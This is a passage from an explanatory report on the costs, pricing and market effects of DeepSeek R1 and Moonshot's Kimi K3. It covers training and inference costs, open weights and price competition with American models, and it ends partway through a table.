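# Cheap, capable Chinese AI models and their economic effects: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and US-Chinese competition

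## The two releases: DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 are large language models, the kind of software that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones of their day, and both companies let the public download them. Share prices fell around each release, with nearly equal losses on the broad American indices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the S&P 500's loss at 1.5% both times. Nvidia and other chip companies fell hardest in 2025, while rival Chinese AI companies fell hardest in 2026. Pricing probably explains much of this difference. R1's price was about a twenty-seventh of its nearest American competitor's, while K3's was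 half or a little more.

### How a language model works and how companies sell one

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by adding that token to the text and predicting again. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are a long list of numbers. R1 has 671 billion of them and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

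Training sets these numbers. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model on large clusters of specialised chips, and a procedure keeps adjusting the weights to improve the model's predictions. The weights stay fixed after training. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, so "cheap" can refer to the cost of training or the cost of inference.

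R1 and K3 both have a mixture-of-experts design, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes as dividing the model into a set of specialised smaller ones. Only a few of these "experts" process each token, so R1 activates 37 billion weights at a time and K3 activates 104 billion. This greatly reduces the computing needed per token, but the whole model must still fit in the memory of the chips that serve it.

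Training also comes in stages. The first and longest produces a base model that is good at continuing text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is how developers make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. The steps improve answers to hard problems, but they also add tokens, which cost money to generate.

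Most people use a model through an app or a subscription, but businesses often use an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which their own software sends text to the model and gets a reply. The developer charges by the token, with one rate for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes, and quotes both in dollars per million tokens. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and some models use far more than others for the same work. Across one standard set of tests, K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, while the median model wrote about 63 million. Cost per task, which is the token price multiplied by the tokens used, is therefore a better comparison than token price alone.

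The last distinction is between closed and open weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers, so customers can use those models only through an app or API. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which are a file of numbers, and anyone with enough hardware may run the model, adapt it or sell access to it. Taboga points out that no single seller can therefore hold the price of an open model far above the cost of renting the chips to run it. Publishing the weights does not make a model fully open source. Mercer and colleagues note that DeepSeek shared R1's weights and an unusual amount of detail about its training. It did not share the training data, so outsiders could use the model but not rebuild it exactly.

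### R1: from a hedge fund to the top of the App Store

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model that competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3's training cost about $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Its researchers first tried reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked examples, and named the result R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then added some worked examples to the training and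 rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which reduced accuracy somewhat. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

Taboga compares the scores published at release and finds R1 broadly level with OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and clearly ahead of the general-purpose models that most customers were using. Mathematics and coding are easy for a computer to grade, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so scores there are weaker evidence of how well a model handles work with no single right answer. Some early users also found R1 brittle and difficult to prompt.

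Benchmark scores alone cannot explain what happened next. On 20 January, the same day R1 came out, Moonshot AI released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, and reported a score of 77.5% on AIME, about two points below R1's. R1 stood out for its price and because people could examine how it worked. Within five days, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had applied a similar training method to a model with only 7 billion weights, using 8,000 mathematics problems, and doubled its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%.

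Investors took most of a week to react to R1. DeepSeek's chat app rose to first place in the American App Store, and analysts published estimates of how R1 would affect spending on chips. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, on Monday the 27th.

### K3: a much larger model at a much higher price

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi models with about a trillion weights each between mid-2025 and mid-2026. K3 has nearly three times as many. It accepts images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model still trailed the two strongest American ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference. Headlines were more favorable, such as Gordon's (2026)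 *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

Outside tests mostly supported the company's own, more modest account. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, gave K3 a score of 57 the next day. That put it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had scored 51. K3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on long office tasks that produce a spreadsheet or presentation. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena preferred K3's web-interface code to that of every leading American model.

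K3's results are less consistent outside coding and office work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) cites a British government test that found K3's hacking skills far behind the frontier, and reports a similar weakness in mathematics. Moonshot's own results, in the model card released with the weights (*Kimi K3*), are also uneven. K3 essentially tied with its rivals on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, scoring 88.3 to Fable 5's 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4, against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of K3's wins are also less certain than the scores suggest. It beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of very long programming jobs, but Fable 5 had fallen back on another model in 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot says may have lowered Fable 5's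 score.

K3 also differed from R1 in price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly four times its rate for the previous model, K2.6. Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost per task on its index at $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2, another capable Chinese model.

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the terms as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and the model card calls them the Kimi K3 License. Until 27 July, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service, which ran short of capacity within days and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Share prices fell on 15–17 July, so investors were reacting to a model that nobody outside Moonshot could yet run. Few could run it even after the weights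 came out, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Weights available | Same day | 27 July 2026 |
| Weights in total / active per token | 671 billion / 37 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
| Standing at release | Level with o1 on mathematics and science | Third on the Intelligence Index |
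| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3.00 / $15.00 |
| Price of a close American rival | $15.00 / $60.00 (o1-preview) | $5.00 / $30.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

### The companies, and who leads in December 2026

Alibaba (the Qwen models), Tencent (Hy, formerly Hunyuan) and TikTok's parent company ByteDance (Doubao) are large technology groups for which AI is one business among several, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax depend mainly on their models. Three weeks before K3, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, which is called Z.ai abroad, became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, so investors could sell their shares when K3 arrived. DeepSeek may also go public. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash,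 Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, relays reports from September of a planned Shanghai listing and a valuation near $74 billion. MiniMax released its newest model, M4, in early December. Its founder gave M4 50 marks out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Google and Meta, like Alibaba, have large businesses outside AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, more like Moonshot, depend on selling AI, but they have far more customers. The American companies keep their strongest models closed, and Chinese developers lead among open-weight models.

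Anthropic and OpenAI have the top models at the end of 2026, and their order depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a newer set of 206 professional tasks.

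The strongest Chinese model on the index in late October was K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score depended heavily on which tests the index used. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) recorded 55 points at its release on 23 October, three behind the leader. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests, partly with private ones whose questions developers cannot have seen. K3.1 Pro dropped to 46, 12 points behind the leader, which stayed at 58. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same version of the index, so K3's 57 from July cannot be compared with Fable 5.2's 65. How far behind the Chinese models are is harder to determine than either gap suggests.

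### From a release to its consequences

The effects of releases like these spread in steps. A developer that can train and run a model cheaply can afford to sell it cheaply. Whether prices then fall across the market depends on the other sellers, who may match the newcomer's price or keep their own because customers are paying for things a download does not include, such as reliable service or a contract with someone to hold liable. Investors revalue companies before this is settled, based on guesses about who will earn less. Buyers respond more slowly, and they may spend their savings on using more AI, which would raise demand for chips rather than reduce it.

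In the meantime, laboratories respond with new models and lower prices, and governments with export controls or bans. All of this affects diffusion, the speed at which an ability that first appears in one country's models turns up in the other's. R1 came at the beginning of this sequence as a cost shock, which is sudden news that a company can make and sell a product far more cheaply than its rivals and investors had assumed. K3 brought no such news. On Taboga's reading, investors learned in July 2026 that the market had one more credible seller at roughly the going price.

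## What DeepSeek's models cost to train and run

The shock over DeepSeek's costs in January 2025 grew out of a figure the company had published a month earlier. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the training run by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for sale in China, with slower links between chips.

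Nearly all the chip-hours went to pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 2,048 chips 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to get the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 each.

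### What the famous figures leave out

DeepSeek warned in the same report that the total covers only the official training run. It excludes staff, earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers compare designs. The total is also an estimate of what renting the hardware would have cost, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. The engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model during the official run, so any failed attempts came before it and are not included in the total.

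During post-training, DeepSeek used models from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. The $5.576 million total includes only $10,000 for post-training, far too little to cover producing those earlier reasoning models. Their cost is presumably part of the research spending that DeepSeek left out.

DeepSeek did not publish R1's cost until later in 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The total was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour, and covers only the work of turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. The first reinforcement-learning run, which produced R1-Zero, used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and cost $202,000. Preparing the worked examples cost $10,000. The second run, which produced R1 itself, used the same chips for about 80 hours and cost $82,000. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier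 experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion weights, which ran on older A100 chips.

Headlines such as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* made this sound like the price of the whole model. That article and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* both explain that the figure excludes the base model, V3, which Scientific American puts at roughly $6 million. DeepSeek's two figures add up to $5.87 million for R1 from start to finish, with the same exclusions as before.

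The largest excluded item is the hardware. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips at DeepSeek, a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that such a fleet cost about $1 billion, but noted that nobody outside the company could be sure of the count. A less precise claim, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, also circulated. Mercer and colleagues record that Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, believed it, and Amodei had said the same in interviews before he corrected himself.

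If the count is right, V3's training run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips for less than two months. At the $20,000 per chip implied by Amodei's total, the 2,048 chips for the run would have cost around $41 million to buy, seven times the headline figure. He argues that the other chips went to research and to models not ready for release, and that DeepSeek's total spending was therefore not very different from an American laboratory's. The Decoder cites outside estimates of V3's cost that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The estimates probably vary so much because each includes a different share of the research and hardware.

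### Is the comparison with American models fair?

People usually compare DeepSeek's $5.576 million with estimates from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Taboga quotes its estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. These also estimate the computing cost of training, so their scope is roughly the same, but outsiders made them, whereas DeepSeek chose the hourly rent used in its own figure.

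Llama is the easiest case to check, because its training hours are public. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts them at 30.84 million on H100s, against V3's 2.788 million on H800s, for a model that performs no better. Llama looks thirty times as expensive as V3 in dollars, but it used only eleven times as many chip-hours. The two ratios differ because $170 million spread over Llama's hours is about $5.50 an hour, while DeepSeek's figure assumes $2. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million. The elevenfold gap is still large, and if anything it slightly understates the difference, since the H100 is the better chip.

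Other models' training hours are much closer to V3's. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives about 6 million hours, on a newer chip, for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on a similar amount of text to V3. It gives 2.1 million hours, fewer than V3 needed, for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released after R1. Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months before his January 2025 essay, cost "a few $10M's" and remained clearly ahead of V3 on many tests. That suggests V3 was several times cheaper than its nearest American rival, rather than one-fiftieth of the cost, the figure that Mercer and colleagues repeat from early commentary.

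The worst comparisons set the cost of one training stage against the cost of training a whole model. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasts the $294,000, which covers only the last stage of R1's training, with Sam Altman's remark in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. The article also gives R1's training time as 80 hours, which leaves out the longer run that produced R1-Zero.

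Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, makes a more careful comparison but overstates the role of DeepSeek's architecture. He finds that GPT-4.5 cost 63 times as much to train as V3, and that American and Chinese developers do not differ significantly in what they pay per unit of computing. He concludes that DeepSeek's architecture accounts for the gap. His findings are fair evidence that Chinese developers did not simply have cheaper computing. But GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much computing as V3, and a good part of that difference must come from OpenAI's decision to train a much bigger model.

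Many people doubted that even the run alone cost only $5.576 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked the figure in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) by comparing the computation the run needed with what the chips could deliver. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full capacity, the cluster could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 55 days, so DeepSeek used roughly 23% of that capacity. If the company had hidden chip-hours, the percentage would be implausibly high, but 23% is unremarkable. Epoch AI was more surprised that the run cost so much than that it cost so little.

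*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar total using standard formulas that predict the computing a model needs from its size. They give about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. Neither check proves the figure because, as Amodei notes while accepting it, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not how much text it was trained on. Epoch AI also guessed that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed, so its estimates can be too high where the papers give little detail.

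### Where the savings came from

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, compares the model with two large open-weight models that have the ordinary "dense" design, which uses every weight to process every token.

| Model | Weights, total / active per token | Computing per training token (billion operations) | Attention memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|
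| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 250 | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion / 72 billion | 394 | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion / 405 billion | 2,448 | 516 KB |

The largest saving in training comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. At most layers, a small router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A ninth, shared expert processes every token. V3 uses only about 5.5% of its weights on a given token, so it needs about a tenth of the computing per token that Llama does. If both models trained on similar amounts of text, this difference explains most of the elevenfold gap in chip-hours.

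The drawback is heavy traffic between chips, because the experts are on different chips and every token has to travel to its eight experts and back at each layer. Epoch AI calculates that over an ordinary network, just sending the tokens to their experts, in one direction of the training computation, would have taken more than eleven days of a 55-day run. The other transfers would have multiplied that several times over. DeepSeek dealt with this by having each chip compute on one batch while data for another was in transit, and by placing experts likely to work together on chips with fast links.

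DeepSeek also had to stop the router from sending too much work to a few experts, which leaves some chips with a backlog and others idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's routing score. The software lowers the score when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their outputs count.

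Compressed attention memory saves money mainly when the model is running. As a model writes, it stores a record of each earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it need not process the whole text again for every new word. DeepSeek's technique, multi-head latent attention, makes each record much smaller and trains the model to work from the compressed version. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, Llama needs about 52 gigabytes of memory for the cache and V3 about 7. Using the smaller records takes extra arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimates that once a text passes about 5,000 tokens, V3 does as much arithmetic on looking back at earlier tokens as on everything else. The tradeoff is worthwhile on modern chips, which usually spend more time waiting for memory than calculating.

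Low-precision arithmetic lowers the cost of both training and running a model. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did the bulk of its multiplication in 8 bits and kept 16 for the values that pass between parts of the model. This halves the memory the weights take up, and chips do 8-bit multiplications faster. Rounding errors can build up over a long run and spoil the training, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the method works in a model this large.

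The last saving explains the $294,000 figure. R1's reinforcement learning was cheap largely because DeepSeek had already paid for V3. Reinforcement learning needs good answers to reward, so it works badly on a model that rarely produces any. V3 could already solve some hard problems, so there were good answers to reward from the start. Mercer and colleagues cite the observation that researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much poorer results, probably because their base models were weaker.

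The method itself was also economical. The standard one, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to judge how well an answer is going. DeepSeek did without it. Its method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from answers like it. A correct answer counts for more when most answers in its group are wrong. In DeepSeek's own test on a small model, the standard method came close to the same accuracy after careful tuning, so the gain is mainly lower computing and memory use.

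### What it costs to run V3 and R1

In early March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of the service that runs both models. In that time, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The Decoder reports that this took an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, which cost $87,072 for the day at $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if every customer had paid R1's prices, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists. The system had recently processed 56.3% of the input and could fetch it from storage. At $0.14 per million tokens, that part would have brought in about $48,000. The rest of the input, at $0.55 per million, would have brought in about $146,000, and the output, at $2.19 per million, about $368,000. DeepSeek put the total at $562,027, which is 545% more than the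 cost. Companies normally state profit margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 85%.

This margin was theoretical, as DeepSeek acknowledged. The company said its actual revenue was substantially lower, because V3 sold for less than R1, the app and website were free, and customers paid less at night. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gives $87,072 as the total daily inference cost, so the figure excludes research and training. It also excludes time when servers would otherwise sit idle, because DeepSeek moves them to research when demand drops at night.

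DeepSeek's cost per token is better supported than its margin. Dividing the whole day's cost by the number of output tokens gives about 52 cents per million, less than a quarter of R1's price. Researchers at LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running models, tried to match DeepSeek's system on 96 rented H100s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that their system cost 20 cents per million output tokens. That figure comes from a benchmark on fully loaded machines, while DeepSeek's is an average over a real day, which may account for much of the difference.

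In January 2025, Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost, and that the thirtyfold price gap with OpenAI's o1 came mostly from OpenAI's margin. DeepSeek's disclosure implies that R1 also sold for several times what the chips cost to run. OpenAI's markup may still have been much larger, but without a figure for o1's running cost, nobody can say how much of the gap came from markup and how much from o1 costing more to run.

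DeepSeek's low running cost depends on having many customers and making them wait. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* explains that a provider lowers its cost per token by having each group of chips handle more users at once, which slows everyone's replies. SemiAnalysis regards this as a deliberate choice by DeepSeek. Mixture of experts makes scale even more important. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that each request activates only 37 billion weights, but different requests activate different ones. A server with many users may therefore have to read nearly all 671 billion from memory, and it needs a very large number of requests to keep the amount of reading per request low.

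A company that downloads the model for its own use does not get these savings. Zhao and colleagues mention that V3 can run on a $10,000 server at nearly 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop at that speed for a year, the server would generate about 630 million tokens, so the hardware would cost roughly $16 per million tokens, before electricity. Spread over three years, it would still cost more than twice what DeepSeek charged per token for R1.

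### A break from the trend, or a point on it?

Amodei's essay, published days after Nvidia's share price fell, makes the best-known argument that DeepSeek had done nothing out of the ordinary. Developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computing. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that the rate had since reached about 4, counting all improvements. On that trend, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a third or a quarter as much to train by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, a gap he equated to a factor of about two in computing. Together, the two adjustments imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, V3 at $5.576 million was, in his words,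 "on-trend at best".

Two of the numbers in this argument are guesses, and only Anthropic can check the range given for the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek's and was writing to defend controls on chip exports. Still, evidence on prices is consistent with the argument. He notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the original GPT-4 fifteen months later at about a tenth of its price, a fall of roughly sixfold a year. Du's data imply about the same rate, with the price of a given level of quality falling by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs because they also fall when sellers accept thinner margins, but they were already declining steeply well before R1.

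Mercer and colleagues trace the use of mixture of experts in language processing to a 2020 Google translation model. DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024 and added compressed attention in V2, the predecessor of V3. Based on V3, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency.

V3 looked more like a break from the trend to outsiders. American laboratories kept their efficiency gains private, so the public benchmark for a strong model with a known training cost was Llama 3.1-405B, which took eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3. V3 was a large improvement on that benchmark, and DeepSeek published its methods. It was also the first time a Chinese company had achieved such a low cost, which Amodei considered the real news. The available evidence suggests that V3's training cost was close to the trend, and that investors and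 the public learned more about that trend in January 2025.

R1's reinforcement learning was cheap because nobody had yet spent much on that stage, so a small outlay brought a large improvement and several companies could produce a good reasoning model at the same time. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, more than DeepSeek spent on R1 but of the same order of magnitude. Amodei expected these low costs to be temporary and wrote that companies were already working to raise such spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

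### What DeepSeek V4 changed

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion. LMSYS (2026) describes a design that extends the earlier savings. V4 stores each expert weight in 4 bits, compared with 8 in V3. Pro has 2.4 times as many weights as V3, but if experts hold nearly all of them, as they do in V3, it takes up about 800 gigabytes, compared with V3's 670. V4 also uses sparse attention, which processes a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. Zhao and colleagues had written that compression did not solve the problem of how much computation attention requires on very long texts.

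The result is that V4 costs no more to run than the much smaller V3. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis measurement of $0.156 per million output tokens, for requests of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. A year before, LMSYS measured $0.20 for V3, with requests of only 2,000 tokens, which are easier to serve. The two tests used different chips and settings, so the drop of about a fifth is approximate. This fits Amodei's expectation that developers would put efficiency gains into larger models.

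Part of the improvement came from the hardware. SemiAnalysis ran the test on an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 chips with very fast links, which ease the traffic between experts that had slowed V3. Zhao and colleagues had calculated that an ordinary network limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user, and that the previous rack of this type could in theory raise the limit to around 1,200.

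Software matters as much as hardware. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked the model for six weeks on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and reported a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days. Much of that gain probably reflects how badly the software ran at first, so cost figures from launch week are a poor guide to what the model costs a month later.

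## How a cheap rival changes the price of AI

The cost of running a model sets a floor under its price, since a company that charges less than it spends on chips and electricity loses money on every request. How far the price stays above that floor depends on what else customers can buy. A cheap rival can therefore bring down the prices of other models without changing what they cost to run. This effect is hard to separate from the fall in running costs, which was already fast in the AI market.

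### Identical and differentiated models

Suppose that companies A and B sell exactly the same model at the same speed, and that producing a million output tokens costs each of them 50 cents. Economists call this the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If A charges $2, B can charge $1.90 and take all of A's customers. A then has a reason to charge $1.80, and the undercutting continues until the price is near 50 cents. At that price neither company earns anything towards the cost of training the model, but they have already spent that money, and charging more would only lose them customers.

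Most products differ in some way, which protects their sellers from price competition. A difference is vertical if all customers agree on which product is better, and horizontal if they disagree, as when one programmer prefers Claude's code and another prefers GPT's. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds both kinds in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models through one connection. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, for example, added to total use without obviously taking customers from other models. If customers bought the most capable model at each price, one model would dominate each price level. Because customers' preferences differ, a company without the best model can still charge more than its marginal cost.

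A little algebra shows how much of a rival's price cut such a company will match. Let $p$ be the company's own price, $r$ the rival's price and $c$ the company's marginal cost, and suppose that it sells the quantity

$$q = a - bp + dr$$

Here $b$ measures how strongly customers react to the company's own price and $d$ how strongly they react to the rival's. The price that maximises the company's profit, $(p-c)q$, is

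$$p^* = \frac{a + bc + dr}{2b}$$

The company lowers its price by 50 cents if its own cost falls by a dollar, and by $d/2b$ dollars if the rival's price falls by a dollar. When customers react to the rival's price 40% as strongly as to the company's own, the second figure is 20 cents, a pass-through of 20%. Pass-through is zero for models that customers never treat as substitutes. Real demand does not follow a straight line, so the exact numbers matter little. But the formula shows that a price cut after a rival's release can have two separate causes, because both the company's cost $c$ and the rival's price $r$ may have fallen.

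Pass-through also takes time, since companies must notice a rival's price and then change their own. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) studies these delays in a simulated market for AI services. In one set-up, sellers cut their prices by less on average than their costs had fallen. The simulation tried only one size of cost reduction, so it doesn't give a general pass-through rate.

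### What open weights change

An open-weight model brings the market closer to the example of A and B, because hosts sell the same product and competition should push its price towards the cost of renting the chips. R1's prices show that this has happened only in part. In 2026 the price tracker modelcompare.dev listed R1 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.18 per million output tokens on SiliconFlow, and at $3 and $7 on Abacus. Another tracker, CloudPrice, lists $1.35 and $5.40 on both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Hosts also differ in speed, reliability and contract terms, and a company that already buys its computing from Amazon may pay extra to avoid dealing with a new supplier. Even SiliconFlow's output price was about four times DeepSeek's own cost of 52 cents, as implied by its 2025 figures. Most hosts of an ageing model probably had higher costs than DeepSeek, which had far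 more traffic to spread over its chips.

Open weights also limit what sellers of closed models can charge. Du describes open reasoning models as implicit price ceilings. A large customer can tell OpenAI that it will move its work to a hosted copy of R1 unless it gets a discount. If OpenAI agrees, the customer stays and its usage doesn't change, even though the open model has lowered the price. Counting only the customers who leave therefore understates the pressure. The ceiling is usually well above the open model's own price, because switching also means testing the new model, rewriting software and perhaps accepting worse results.

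Evidence on how strongly customers respond to price is weak. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that closed models keep their pricing power for important work. But the study compared different models, and better models tend to cost more, which hides part of the effect of price. If customers responded so little to a single model's price, its seller could raise the price and lose few customers. Sellers often cut prices instead, which suggests that they expect a stronger response.

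### R1 and o1: a price gap too big to explain away

DeepSeek (2025) launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Suppose a user asks each model a question of 2,000 tokens, and each writes 10,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning:

| | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 input tokens | $0.0011 | $0.03 |
| 10,000 output tokens | $0.0219 | $0.60 |
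| Total | $0.023 | $0.63 |
| Total for 1,000 such questions | $23 | $630 |

The example assumes that both models write the same amount, which may not be true. Even if R1 wrote twice as many tokens as o1, it would cost a fourteenth as much. The two models scored about the same on benchmarks, so many customers could expect similar answers for a small fraction of the price.

Du concludes from this gap that reasoning models were expensive because of market power rather than cost, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. DeepSeek's own cost figures support his argument for R1, but o1's running cost is unknown.

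### Why a cheaper token may not mean a cheaper answer

K3's discount was small enough for differences in token use to matter. Its input and output prices were 60% and 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost only 29% less with K3, according to Taboga.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the index | Output speed (tokens per second) |
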